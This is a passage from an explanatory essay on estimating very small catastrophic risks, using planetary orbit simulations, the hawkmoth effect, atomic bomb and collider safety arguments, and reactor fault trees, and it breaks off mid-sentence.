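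In one of the 2,501 simulations, Mars's orbit stretched as well, and after 3.4 billion years the whole inner solar system became unstable. Laskar and Gastineau ran 201 variations on this case. The Earth collided with Mars in 29 of them, with Venus in 18 and with Mercury in one. *Highly stable evolution of Earth's future orbit* (2015) raises the possibility that the instability came from calculating Mercury's closest approaches too coarsely. The Earth's orbit remained stable in all 1,600 of that study's simulations. This is reassuring, but it is still compatible with a true probability of instability of almost 0.2%.

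Abbot, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Simple physics and integrators accurately reproduce Mercury instability statistics*, added two sets of 2,750 simulations and pooled them with the two older sets, which made 9,601 in total. The risk rises steeply with time. They fitted a line to its logarithm:

log₁₀(10,000 × P) = −0.413 + 0.469 × T

where P is the probability that Mercury's orbit has become unstable within T billion years. The formula gives the following values, the first of which lies outside the range they fitted.

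| Billions of years from now | Probability that Mercury's orbit has become unstable |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.011% |
| 2 | 0.034% |
| 3 | 0.10% |
| 4 | 0.29% |
| 5 | 0.86% |

Some of the four sets included Pluto, and one included the Moon and the friction of its tides, but these differences had no detectable effect on the result. General relativity does affect it, though it accounts for only 0.43 of the 5.58 arcseconds by which Mercury's orbit turns each year. Without relativity, Mercury's orbit would turn at a rate closer to that of Jupiter's. Laskar reports that in a purely Newtonian solar system the probability of a collision within five billion years would be 60%.

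The computer's arithmetic can also introduce errors. A simulation moves the planets forward in small steps of time, and Abbot and colleagues had used steps of about eight days in an earlier set of 1,008 runs. At around four billion years, Mercury was lost more often in that set than in most of the others. They think the steps were probably too long, so they left the set out of the pool.

### Adding the stars

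All of these simulations treated the solar system as isolated, so their agreement could not show how anything outside it would affect the orbits. Agreement among the three systems that tracked 2024 YR4 likewise could not show the effect of something all three had left out.

A few groups had begun to simulate the effects of passing stars. In *On the long-term stability of the Solar System* (2022), 20 of 1,920 simulations with weak stellar flybys ended with Mercury hitting Venus, which is about the usual 1%. In *Future trajectories of the Solar System* (2023), Raymond, Kaib and colleagues simulated 12,000 strong flybys, in which a star passes within 100 au of the Sun. Such a flyby has about a 1% chance of happening in any billion years. All eight planets survived with a probability of 95.6%, but the simulations covered only 20 million years after the flyby, which turned out to be too short.

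Kaib and Raymond (2025), in *The Influence of Passing Field Stars on the Solar System's Dynamical Future*, simulated the whole five billion years. They ran five sets of 1,000 simulations with all eight planets and Pluto, and shifted the planets' starting positions at random by up to 2 cm. In the first set, each simulation had its own random sequence of passing stars, with masses and speeds that match those of stars near the Sun. The second set was a control with the same starting positions and stars, but with the stars' masses divided by 1,000.

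Five of the 1,000 simulations with stars lost at least one planet, compared with one of the 1,000 controls. That difference could easily be luck, but four of the five had a flyby among the strongest 4% or so, which is better evidence that the stars were responsible. By chance alone, at least four of five would have such a strong flyby about once in 100,000 tries.

In one of the five, a star with a quarter of the Sun's mass passes within 55 au of the Sun after 1.3 billion years. The encounter makes the orbits of Uranus and Neptune more eccentric, and Pluto leaves the solar system about 400 million years later. Mars is lost well before Mercury, and every inner planet is eventually ejected or hits another planet.

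To get a usable number, Kaib and Raymond concentrated on strong flybys. A pull that moved the Sun and planets equally would do no harm, so they measured how unequal it is:

strength = 2GM / (v × b²)

Here G is the gravitational constant, M is the star's mass, v its speed, and b how close it would come if gravity did not bend its path. Halving the distance makes the flyby four times as strong. Only 5% of the simulated solar systems met a flyby stronger than 0.45 metres per second per au in five billion years. Kaib and Raymond therefore ran two further sets in which every simulation got one flyby above that limit. Of these 2,000 simulations, 225 lost a planet, or 11.3%. Hence

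P(a star makes the solar system lose a planet) = 0.05 × 0.113 = 0.56%

with an uncertainty of 0.08 points. In 98% of the unstable cases Mercury was among the planets lost. The earlier studies of an isolated solar system had put Mercury's risk at 0.8 to 1%, so the stars increase it by 50 to 80%.

The added 0.56% is better supported than the percentage increase. It comes from 225 cases, and planets were lost at similar rates when Kaib and Raymond used a second program to repeat their fifth set, which varied the strength of the flyby. For the percentage increase, they took the 0.8 to 1% from other groups because their own controls went unstable in only 0.1% of cases. They attribute this partly to bad luck and partly to their main program, which may understate Mercury's own tendency to go unstable. Both the added 0.56% and the percentage increase assume that the Sun's neighbourhood stays about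 as crowded as it is now.

| Outcome within five billion years | Probability due to passing stars |
|---|---|
| Pluto ejected or otherwise lost | 3.9% |
| Pluto stays but loses its protected orbit | 1–2% |
| Mercury lost | About 0.56% |
| Mars lost | 0.28% |
| Earth ejected or hit by another planet | 0.22% |
| Venus lost | 0.18% |

Earlier work had found Pluto completely stable. It goes around the Sun twice for every three circuits of Neptune, and this rhythm keeps the two apart even though their orbits cross. A strong stellar flyby can break the rhythm, which gives Pluto an overall chance of about 5% of becoming unstable. Most of the risk to the Earth comes from collisions, usually with Venus, that it survives as a planet. The probability that it is lost altogether is only about 0.06%. The risk to life on Earth is smaller than these numbers suggest, because the brightening Sun will probably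 make the planet uninhabitable within two billion years. Kaib and Raymond put the chance that a passing star changes how long the Earth stays habitable at about one in 1,000.

Passing stars also change when a disaster is likely. Mercury's own instability needs billions of years to develop, but a star can pass at any time, so stars are the more probable cause for the next 4 to 4.5 billion years. Half of the losses came more than 1.7 billion years after the flyby, so simulations that covered only 20 million years had missed many of them.

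### Why the missing cause could be added

Astronomers had known for decades that stars pass the Sun, but they usually left these stars out of their calculations because most flybys are harmless and the solar system alone was hard enough to compute. Kaib and Raymond needed no new law to include them, because a star's gravity acts on a planet in the same way as Jupiter's. In the general form from the first section, each star adds its mass, path and time of arrival to x.

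Astronomers can also count stars and measure how fast they move. Kaib and Raymond used such surveys to estimate that about 19 stars per million years pass within one parsec (3.26 light-years) of the Sun. Measurements by the Gaia satellite suggest a similar figure, 22. Engineers who overlook a way for a reactor to fail usually have neither a common physical law nor a count from which to estimate the risk.

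The correction less than doubled Mercury's risk but raised Pluto's from zero to about 5%. Omitting a cause distorts a calculated risk most when that risk is very low, as the fault-tree handbook warned about machines.

The model is still missing giant molecular clouds, huge clouds of gas that the Sun has passed through or near and will meet again. These clouds are clumpy, and a dense clump close to the Sun might disturb the planets significantly, whereas a smooth cloud would be too spread out to have much effect. Kaib and Raymond say nobody knows how large the disturbance would be. The remedy is the same as for stars, although the clumps are probably harder to count.

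### Can a small fault ruin the probabilities?

Chaos prevents astronomers from predicting a single path for the planets over five billion years, but they can still calculate the probabilities of different paths. In *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*, Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014) argue that such probabilities are reliable only if the model is perfect, because even a slight structural error can make a chaotic model's probabilities badly misleading.

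They demonstrate this with an imaginary fish pond. Let r be the number of fish as a fraction of the most the pond can hold. A modeller believes that each week's value follows from the last by the rule

next r = 4r(1 − r)

This simple rule is chaotic. The true rule in their example is slightly different:

next r = 0.9 × 4r(1 − r) + 0.1 × (16/5) × (r − 2r³ + r⁴)

In a single week the two rules never disagree by more than 0.005. If both start from exactly 0.3, they give the following values.

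| Week | Modeller's rule | True rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| 2 | 0.538 | 0.540 |
| 4 | 0.022 | 0.025 |
| 6 | 0.321 | 0.346 |
| 8 | 0.448 | 0.345 |
| 10 | 0.043 | 0.347 |

The starting value was exact, so the whole difference comes from the rule. A small difference roughly doubles each week on average, and 0.005 doubled eight times exceeds the entire range of r.

Forecasters usually cope with chaos by predicting a spread of outcomes, so Frigg and colleagues ran 1,024 nearby starting values through both rules. The two spreads overlapped fairly well after two and four weeks but barely at all after eight, when the modeller would have called what actually happened nearly impossible. Frigg and colleagues repeated this for 2,048 different starting points. At eight weeks, the two forecasts roughly agreed in about a quarter of the cases, and in almost half they were about as far apart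 as in the first example.

Even the four-week forecasts, which look good, can be expensive. Frigg and colleagues imagine that the modeller opens a casino and takes bets on the fish four weeks ahead, at odds set by his own probabilities. Nine gamblers follow simple rules, such as always staking a tenth of their money on outcomes that the casino rates between 1/16 and 1/8. They know nothing that the casino does not. In a game of 2,500 rounds, seven of the nine made at least ten times their money. When Frigg and colleagues gave the casino a million pounds and repeated the game 2,048 times, it went bust every time, within 40 rounds at the latest. (The example is a little unfair, since a real casino or insurer builds in a margin.)

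Sensitivity to small faults in a model is called the hawkmoth effect, by analogy with the butterfly effect, which is sensitivity to small differences in the starting state. Frigg and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a nonlinear model for prediction should first show that it is structurally stable, meaning that a small change to its equations only slightly changes the paths it predicts.

### The replies, and what they mean for the planets

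The philosopher Eric Winsberg and several co-authors reject this, mainly because of its implications for climate science. In *Missing the Forest for the Fish*, Winsberg discusses who bears the burden of proof. In *The adventures of climate science in the sweet land of idle arguments*, Winsberg and Goodwin (2016) dispute that the argument gives a general reason to distrust such models. They think that even if a hawkmoth effect existed, it would not threaten what climate scientists know. *An antidote for hawkmoths* examines the theorems about structural stability that Frigg and colleagues rely on.

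Those theorems do seem to provide weak support. If a system is not structurally stable, a small change to its equations will eventually alter some of its paths. This does not establish how soon the paths differ or how many do, and a forecaster needs to know both. Frigg and colleagues admit that they have no rigorous proof that the probabilities diverge in general, only an argument that this is plausible. In *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths* (2022), Frigg and Smith reply that the criticisms fail. They claim there that if a model is structurally unstable, then structural error limits the probability forecasts it can make. This conditional claim is easier to defend than the 2014 claim about nonlinear models in general, but it leaves open which models are unstable.

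The planets' orbits provide evidence for both sides. Leaving out relativity changes the rate at which Mercury's orbit turns by less than half an arcsecond a year, yet raises the estimated risk from about 1% to 60%. This is as good an example of the hawkmoth effect as the fish pond, and it comes from a real system. But simulations with and without the Moon, Pluto and the tides gave the same risk within the sampling error, so the size of an omission is evidently a poor guide to its effect. Relativity matters so much because it keeps Mercury's orbit from turning in step with Jupiter's.

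The planetary question is also easier than the casino's, because the astronomers want to know how often Mercury is lost at any time in five billion years, whereas the casino needs the state of the pond in a particular week. Even in the fish pond, the two forecasts became similar again after 16 and 32 weeks, once both had spread over the whole range of r. Frigg and colleagues warn that forecasts from other pairs of models may not become similar again, and the 60% for a Newtonian solar system suggests they are right.

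The practical way to test any particular model is to change its equations and run it again. The planetary studies have in effect done this with relativity, the Moon, the tides, the time step and the stars, and only relativity changed Mercury's risk by more than a factor of two. The test covers only the changes someone thinks to make, but for the planets there are few candidates, and molecular clouds are the obvious next one to try.

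## Disasters that have never happened: the first atomic bomb and particle colliders

Astronomers have never seen a planet leave the solar system, but they can test the law of gravity by observing the planets' orbits. Physicists had to judge the safety of the first atomic bomb test in the 1940s and of new particle colliders around 2000, experiments that would create conditions no laboratory had created before. In each case, someone had suggested a way the experiment might destroy the world. The physicists had no past cases to count, and running the experiment to find out would have meant risking the disaster.

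### Could a bomb ignite the air?

Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can fuse and release energy. Scientists at Los Alamos, the laboratory that built the first atomic bomb, worried that an explosion might heat the air enough for this fusion to spread through the whole atmosphere. They became convinced that it would not, and the first test went ahead in July 1945. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller set out the argument in a 1946 report, which Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* describes as a summary of the calculations.

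A fire spreads only if each newly heated region gains more energy than it loses. In hot air the gain comes from fusion. The main loss comes from electrons, which take energy from the hot nuclei and give it off as radiation whenever a nucleus deflects them. Air is transparent to this radiation, so the energy escapes. The three physicists compared the two rates:

safety factor = energy lost to radiation / energy gained from fusion

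If the safety factor is above 1 at every temperature, the reaction dies out. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the physicists chose assumptions that exaggerated the danger. They supposed that nuclei react whenever they touch, and that every reaction releases 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV) of energy.

Even so, the losses always exceeded the gains. But the margin shrank as the temperature rose, reaching a factor of about 1.6 slightly above 10 MeV, or more than 100 billion degrees. The physicists found this disquieting, so they also calculated what it would take to reach that temperature. Fusion products would escape from a small pocket of hot air before passing on their energy, so the bomb would have to heat a sphere about 57 metres in radius, which contains some 4 × 10³¹ nuclei. At 10 MeV each nucleus carries 15 MeV on average, so the total is 6 × 10³² MeV. A kilogram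 of bomb material releases about 4 × 10²⁶ MeV, so the bomb would have to consume 1,500 tonnes of it and put all the energy into the air. The first bomb contained about six kilograms of plutonium, and the physicists thought that at most 1% of a bomb's energy would be available for this kind of heating.

This deduction uses no past cases, but it produces a safety margin instead of a probability. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the physicist Adrian Kent (2003) notes that the three left open a "distant probability" that the air might burn in some more complicated way. They wanted further work because the argument was complex and lacked a good experimental basis.

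In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck reported that Arthur Compton, one of the leaders of the bomb project, had told her he would have stopped the test if the chance of catastrophe had been more than three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. Kent found nothing in the 1946 report from which anyone could calculate such a figure. In 2000 he asked Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem at Los Alamos, about it. Bethe replied through a colleague that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large. Bethe had avoided numbers when he reassured a Senate committee after the war. Time quotes him as saying that igniting the air or the sea seemed "extremely unlikely". The three-in-a-million figure was therefore probably a subjective estimate that was mistaken for a deductive one.

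### Strangelets at Brookhaven

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory was about to start its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together at nearly the speed of light. Some people feared that it would make a black hole. Johnson (2009), in *The Black Hole Case*, recounts how the physicist Frank Wilczek tried to calm them in a published reply, but also raised a different danger, the strangelet. He called a strangelet disaster "not plausible", but the press reported on it anyway.

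Ordinary nuclei consist of two kinds of quark, up and down. Theorists have speculated that matter that also contains a third kind, the strange quark, might be more stable. A strangelet is a small lump of this matter. *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* (Dar, De Rújula and Heinz, 1999) describes how a disaster would unfold. A negatively charged strangelet would attract a positively charged nucleus and absorb it. It would keep growing until, at about a third of a billionth of a gram, it was heavy enough to sink to the centre of the Earth. Eventually it might consume the whole planet and leave a ball about 100 metres in radius.

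Brookhaven asked four physicists to review the dangers. Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, argue that a strangelet disaster needs four things to be true, and they find each of them unlikely:

- Strange matter is stable in bulk. Searches have found no trace of any.
- Very small lumps of it last long enough to do harm. In theory, surface effects make small lumps unstable.
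- A collision of gold nuclei can make such a lump. Theory suggests that these collisions are a poor way to do it, and that RHIC would be worse at it than earlier, weaker machines.
- The lump is negatively charged. Strange quarks are heavier than the other two kinds, so stable strange matter should contain fewer of them, which leaves it with a positive charge. A positive strangelet would repel nuclei and sit harmlessly in the wall of the machine.

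They thought this was enough to rule out a disaster. Their argument, like the atmosphere report's, is deductive and yields no probability. Theorists are also less sure about strange matter than about gravity, because they know the equations for quarks but often cannot solve them. Jaffe and colleagues therefore trust the theory only where it leaves a margin of many orders of magnitude.

### Collisions that nature has already made

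Cosmic rays, which are fast nuclei from space, have been colliding with things for billions of years. Physicists can count those collisions and note that no disaster followed. This is an inductive argument, with natural collisions as the reference class.

It works best for another feared disaster, in which a violent collision tips empty space into a state of lower energy. The change would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything. About 10⁴⁷ comparable collisions have already taken place close enough for their effects to have reached us, and RHIC planned 2 × 10¹¹ over ten years. Hence the bound

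2 × 10¹¹ / 10⁴⁷ = 2 × 10⁻³⁶

For strangelets, Jaffe and colleagues looked at the Moon, which has no atmosphere to protect it. Fast iron nuclei hit iron nuclei on its surface about 6 × 10¹⁰ times a second, or about 10²⁸ times in five billion years, and the Moon has survived. The same division would give 2 × 10⁻¹⁷, but the collisions differ. In RHIC the nuclei meet head-on at equal speeds, so a strangelet could come out almost at rest. On the Moon a fast nucleus hits a stationary one, and any strangelet they produce flies on at nearly the speed of light and may break up in the rock before it stops. The physicists therefore had to model how fast strangelets emerge and how well they survive. Their bounds for ten years of running RHIC ranged from 2 × 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵, depending on the energy needed to make a strangelet and on whether iron is a fair substitute for gold. If only collisions between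 gold-like nuclei count, the Moon gives no useful bound.

Dar and colleagues avoided the speed problem by considering cosmic rays that hit each other head-on in space. A slow strangelet from such a collision would drift among the gas until a new star swept it up, and it would then destroy the star in something like a supernova. Let p be the probability that one collision makes a dangerous strangelet. They calculated that a star like the Sun would contain about 10¹⁶ × p strangelets. A galaxy has about 2.5 × 10¹⁰ stars, and spreading their destruction over 10¹⁰ years gives 2.5 × 10¹⁶ × p explosions a year. Astronomers see at most about five supernovae per galaxy in a thousand years, and would have noticed if a new kind had added half as many again. Therefore

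2.5 × 10¹⁶ × p < 0.0025, so p < 10⁻¹⁹

With 2 × 10¹⁰ collisions a year, the risk from RHIC is below 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year.

The supernova count is an observation, but its connection to RHIC is deduced from a model of how strangelets behave. In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, Kent (2000) played devil's advocate and looked for ways the model could fail. A strangelet might last long enough to be dangerous on Earth but decay before any star could sweep it up. Or it might become harmless after absorbing hydrogen, which fills space, but keep growing when it meets the Earth's heavier nuclei. Kent argued that no bound follows from data alone, and that a bound of one in 50 million needs assumptions whose chance of being wrong is no higher than that.

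### Black holes at CERN

The next scare concerned the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, first switched on in 2008. By then, according to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), advances in string theory had undermined the assumptions behind Wilczek's conclusion that accelerators could not make black holes. If space has extra dimensions, gravity might be much stronger at very short distances, and the LHC might produce microscopic black holes.

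Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, made their case in layers, each meant to hold even if the previous one fails. The first layer is the theoretical prediction that a microscopic black hole made in a collider would evaporate in about 10⁻²⁷ seconds. Stephen Hawking's original derivation has known weaknesses, but several other derivations give the same result. More generally, quantum mechanics predicts that a heavy object decays unless a conservation law prevents it, and no such law protects these black holes.

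If black holes made at the LHC were stable after all, most would start with an electric charge, because the quarks that form them are charged. Cosmic rays would have made charged black holes too, and these would have stopped inside the Earth, which has survived. A black hole from the LHC could therefore be dangerous only if it lost its charge, and the known way of losing it depends on much the same quantum effects as evaporation.

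The longest part of the paper covers the case in which this has happened too, so that the black hole is both stable and neutral. One made by cosmic rays would pass straight through the Earth, but a slow one from the LHC might stay. How fast it grows depends on the distance at which gravity changes from its unfamiliar short-range form to the usual one. If that distance is below about 20 nanometres, a black hole would take longer to consume the Earth than the Sun's remaining lifetime. If it is above about 1.5 nanometres, black holes made by cosmic rays would get stuck in white dwarfs, the very dense remains of stars, and destroy them much faster than they would destroy the Earth. But astronomers know of white dwarfs more than a billion years old. These two ranges overlap and together cover every possible distance. To be safe, Giddings and Mangano assumed the fastest plausible growth in the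 Earth and the slowest in the stars.

They found no significant risk but, like the other groups, gave no probability for it. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that physicists had still not published a probability, although Mangano had mentioned figures below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk at Oxford.

### Is one in 50 million small?

The supernova bound limits the risk of disaster from RHIC over ten years to 2 × 10⁻⁸, or one in 50 million. Dar and colleagues called this bound safe and stringent. Kent multiplied it by the six billion people then alive and got 120 expected deaths. He argued that nobody would have approved a machine that was certain to kill 120 people, and that a small chance of killing everybody is at least as bad as a certain loss of the same expected size. By the same calculation, the weakest bound from the Moon, 10⁻⁵, allows 60,000 expected deaths.

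He compared this with British rules for nuclear waste, which are meant to keep the risk of killing a handful of people below about one in a million a year. By the same standard, the risk of killing everyone would have to be below about 10⁻¹⁵ a year, even if future generations count for nothing.

Some of the physicists' statements were wrong. Dar and colleagues had written that it was safe to run RHIC for 500 million years, but a risk of 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year allows for a high probability of destroying the Earth over that time. In the first version of their report, the Brookhaven reviewers described a bound of roughly one in 10,000 as a comfortable margin. Kent later guessed how this had happened. The reviewers' calculation showed that if RHIC were almost certain to destroy the Earth, cosmic rays would have made about 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon, which could not have survived. But if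 the risk were one in 10,000, the expected number of dangerous strangelets would be one, and the Moon would have had a 37% chance of surviving. The Moon's survival therefore rules out near-certain destruction, but is only weak evidence against a one in 10,000 risk.

In response, the physicist Álvaro De Rújula told *New Scientist* that it was "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population. This is a poor answer, because expected losses are a standard measure of risk. The Brookhaven group withdrew its comments about comfortable margins and declined to say what level of risk would be acceptable. Its revised report bases its argument on theory, and adds that the odd properties a strangelet would need for the astronomical bounds not to apply would not make RHIC any more likely to produce one.

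This is a better reply, and Kent accepts that the revision was scientifically adequate. He also stresses that a bound is only an upper limit, and that the true risk is zero if current theory is correct. But he was troubled that the US government had approved the experiment partly based on the first version, and that, as far as he knew, Brookhaven never asked the government again.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

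If current theory is correct, there is nothing to worry about, so the remaining risk lies in the chance that it is not. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turn this into a formula. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. A report that calculates a risk gives only P(X|A), the probability of X if A is true. The probability people need is

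P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report calculates a risk of one in a billion. The argument looks solid, so we give it only a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed we still think a catastrophe very unlikely, again one in a thousand. Then

P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 0.000000001 + 0.000001

The total is about one in a million, a thousand times the calculated risk, and 99.9% of it comes from the second term. If the physicists improved their calculation and got one in a trillion, the total would hardly change. The correction does not matter for larger risks, and the same allowance would leave asteroid 2024 YR4's 3.1% chance of impact essentially unchanged.

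If the calculated risk is already close to zero, a mistake in the calculation probably means that the true risk is higher, because nearly every other possible value is higher. In most other estimates, a mistake could just as well mean that the true value is lower.

Ord and colleagues estimate how often arguments are flawed from the rate at which journals retract papers, which was about 6 in 100,000 in a large medical database. They cite a statistical model suggesting that the rate would be between one in 1,000 and one in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. They also looked at hospitals, where about 1 to 2% of drug doses are wrong despite the pressure to get the arithmetic right. This led them to suggest a rate of one mistake in 1,000 for each simple calculation in a risk assessment. The supernova bound takes about 30 steps. Even at one mistake in 10,000 per step,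 the chance of a flaw somewhere is 0.3%, far higher than the risk the argument was meant to exclude.

These are inductive estimates with a loose reference class, since medical papers and drug charts are not much like a physics calculation that several groups have checked. But physicists also make serious mistakes. On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, in the Marshall Islands. Its designers expected 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had left out the reactions of the lithium-7 in the bomb, which released a great deal of energy. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died. This was the simplest kind of structural error, a missing cause, and the experts who made it understood the underlying physics and knew the stakes.

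It came from the same laboratory as the atmosphere report, and an error that large would exceed the report's smallest margin, 1.6. But the bomb designers had made a best guess, which an overlooked reaction could easily make wrong. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller had assumed that nitrogen reacts as readily as it possibly could, so they had little left to overlook about nitrogen.

The collider arguments were also flawed, because anyone who asks whether the Earth has survived must live on a planet that did. Survival alone is therefore weak evidence of how often planets are destroyed. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out in 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years. They corrected the argument by considering when planets form. If disasters were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed rather late. This gave a bound of less than 10⁻¹² a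 year, lower than the supernova bound, so the original conclusion still held.

Kent's critique also contained an error, overstating one of the Brookhaven bounds by a factor of two. He corrected it only in 2015, after Eric Johnson queried the figure.

### Where the second term comes from

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor quote Bostrom's remark that the final probability must account for how error-prone the risk assessment is, and that this factor "often dominates" when the risk is small and the stakes are high. They agree, but object that any such allowance has to be a guess. This objection applies to both quantities in the second term.

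In the worked example, lowering P(X|not A), the probability of disaster if the safety argument is flawed, from one in a thousand to one in a million reduces the total probability from one in a million to about one in 500 million. We can't use the calculation to choose between these two values, and Ord and colleagues concede that hardly anyone knows what value to use. For the LHC, they calculate that P(X|not A) would have to be below 0.15% if society accepted 1,000 expected deaths and only one in 10,000 such safety arguments were flawed. They consider it too bold to assume this without a further argument.

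That seems too pessimistic. Even if the safety argument is flawed, a disaster would still require extra dimensions of the right kind to exist, and the black holes to be stable and lose their charge. Most physicists consider at least the second condition close to impossible. But this is again a judgement, and it relies on the same theories that might be wrong.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends rough numbers of this kind. Decision-makers often have only imprecise, disputed probabilities from experts, but they still have to choose, since doing nothing is also a choice. Ord and colleagues also apply their formula to their own method. Even if there is a 90% chance that the method is wrong and the report's one in a billion should stand, the remaining 10% chance of a one-in-a-million risk makes the total about one in 10 million, a hundred times the report's figure. The guess is very uncertain,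 but ignoring the second term is worse, because it amounts to guessing that the term is zero.

Physicists can shrink the second term by adding more arguments. If two arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the flaws are independent, the probability that both fail is one in a million. With P(X|not A) still at one in a thousand, the second term drops from one in a million to one in a billion. But independence is hard to achieve. If one in ten of the flaws in the first argument would also invalidate the second, the probability that both fail is one in 10,000, and the second term shrinks only tenfold. Kent warned that the strangelet arguments overlap in this way, because the astronomical bounds also depend on theory, and a surprise about strange matter could invalidate both.

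Giddings and Mangano did better because their estimates of how fast a black hole grows would hold even if Hawking was wrong about evaporation. The estimates depend mainly on the black hole's pull at distances much larger than itself, where the physics is well tested. Their two earlier layers of argument are less independent of each other, because evaporation and the loss of charge both depend on similar quantum effects.

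Ord and colleagues also recommend giving the job to two teams that repeatedly criticise each other. One team estimates the risk, and the second tries to show that the danger is real. Kent had done the second team's work alone in 2000, after RHIC had started.

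## Nuclear reactors and the Space Shuttle: risk built up from parts

The Los Alamos physicists could argue that the air would not burn at all, but a nuclear reactor's core can melt, so engineers have to estimate how often it will. When the United States began building large commercial reactors, none had melted down, so there were no cases to count. But industry had many records of pumps that failed to start and valves that stuck. Engineers used these to calculate how often a core would melt because enough parts had failed together.

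Before that, the government relied on guesses. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* describes a 1957 Brookhaven calculation that a severe accident could kill 3,400 people. The Atomic Energy Commission polled experts on how likely this was and settled on a subjective estimate of about one in a million per reactor per year, though it admitted that nobody would ever know the exact figure. Fifteen years later, the Commission paid for a deductive estimate.

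### Fault trees and event trees

Shutting down a reactor stops the splitting of atoms, but the radioactive fragments keep giving off heat. Without water to carry the heat away, the fuel melts. Reactors therefore have emergency pumps and a containment building to trap radioactivity if the pumps fail. The following example uses invented numbers for a simple plant in which two backup pumps feed the core through one valve.

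A fault tree starts from a failure and works back to the combinations of smaller failures that would cause it. In this plant, no emergency water reaches the core if the valve stays shut or if both pumps fail. Engineers add the probabilities where either failure is enough, and multiply them where both are necessary. If the valve sticks once in 10,000 demands and each pump fails once in 100, then

P(no water) = 1/10,000 + (1/100 × 1/100) = 1/5,000

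An event tree starts from an initial fault and works forward. Suppose a cooling pipe breaks once in 1,000 years. Emergency water then either arrives or does not. If it doesn't, the core melts, and the containment building either traps most of the radioactivity or, one time in ten, fails early. Multiplying the frequency of pipe breaks by the probabilities along each branch gives the following frequencies.

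| Emergency water | Containment building | Outcome | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrives | Not needed | Core intact | About once in 1,000 years |
| Does not arrive | Holds | Core melts, small release | Once in 5.6 million years |
| Does not arrive | Fails early | Core melts, large release | Once in 50 million years |

Together, the two branches that end in a melted core would occur once in 5 million years. Engineers repeat this calculation for every initial fault they can think of and add the results to get the probability of a core melt.

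In the general form from the first section, x is a list of which parts work and which have failed, and h(x) is 1 if that combination melts the core. Fifty parts that can each work or fail allow about a quadrillion combinations, so nobody can check them all. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, describe the trees as a way to narrow these to a manageable number that matter. They consider the logic sound but point out that working and failed aren't the only possible states. A valve can leak, and a fire can be small or large.

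### When one cause disables both pumps

Multiplying 1/100 by 1/100 is correct only if the pumps fail independently. But the two pumps may come from the same factory, draw power from the same cable and stand in the same room, and the same technician may have serviced both badly. Engineers call the failure of several parts from a single cause a common-cause failure.

Suppose that a tenth of each pump's failures have a cause that disables both. Each pump still fails once in 100 demands, but this now consists of a 0.001 chance that both fail from the shared cause and a 0.009 chance that the pump fails by itself. Hence

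P(both fail) = 0.001 + (0.009 × 0.009) = 0.00108

or about once in 900 demands instead of once in 10,000. Nearly all of this comes from the shared cause. A third pump of the same kind would make a triple failure a one in a million event if the pumps were independent. With the shared cause it is still about one in 1,000, so the third pump is almost useless. A pump of a different make, with its own power supply in another building, would help much more.

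Testing each pump separately reveals nothing about the link between them, just as testing each die separately would not reveal that one copied the other in the first section's example. Records of joint failures would reveal the link, but these are rare, so engineers often have to guess the size of the shared part.

### The Reactor Safety Study and its critics

The first full calculation of this kind was the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400, 1975). Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology directed about 60 people for three years, at a cost of about four million dollars. They examined thousands of possible accident paths and estimated the probability of a core melt at one in 20,000 per reactor per year. They thought the estimate could be wrong by a factor of five in either direction.

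The team estimated the number of deaths from 140,000 combinations of possible radioactive releases, weather records and census data. Most core melts would kill nobody, because the containment building would hold long enough. The team put the chance of an accident that killed 1,000 or more people soon afterwards at one in 100 million per reactor per year. For 100 reactors that is one in a million per year, which they compared with the chance of a meteorite killing as many people in an American city.

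Rasmussen's team admitted that nobody could prove the list of accidents complete, but thought it unlikely that they had missed one that would significantly change the total risk. The summary for the public was confident, and according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's own history, this confidence hid the uncertainty. After strong criticism, the Commission appointed a review group in 1977 under the physicist Harold Lewis.

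Lewis and colleagues could not tell whether one in 20,000 was too high or too low. The team had given operators no credit for improvising in an emergency, which raised the estimate, but its treatment of failures with a shared cause may have lowered it. But the reviewers were sure that the stated uncertainty was much too small. For example, the team had studied only two reactors in detail and applied the results to 98 others without allowing for their differences. Some of the 98 lacked an automatic pump shutdown that made one type of core melt ten times less likely.

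Their best example concerns control rods, which slide into the core to stop the chain reaction. The team wanted the probability that three neighbouring rods would all fail to go in. One rod fails about once in 10,000 times. If the rods are independent, all three fail once in 10¹² times. If instead one failure in 100 has a shared cause that stops all three, they fail together once in a million times. The team had no way to choose between these figures, so it took the geometric mean:

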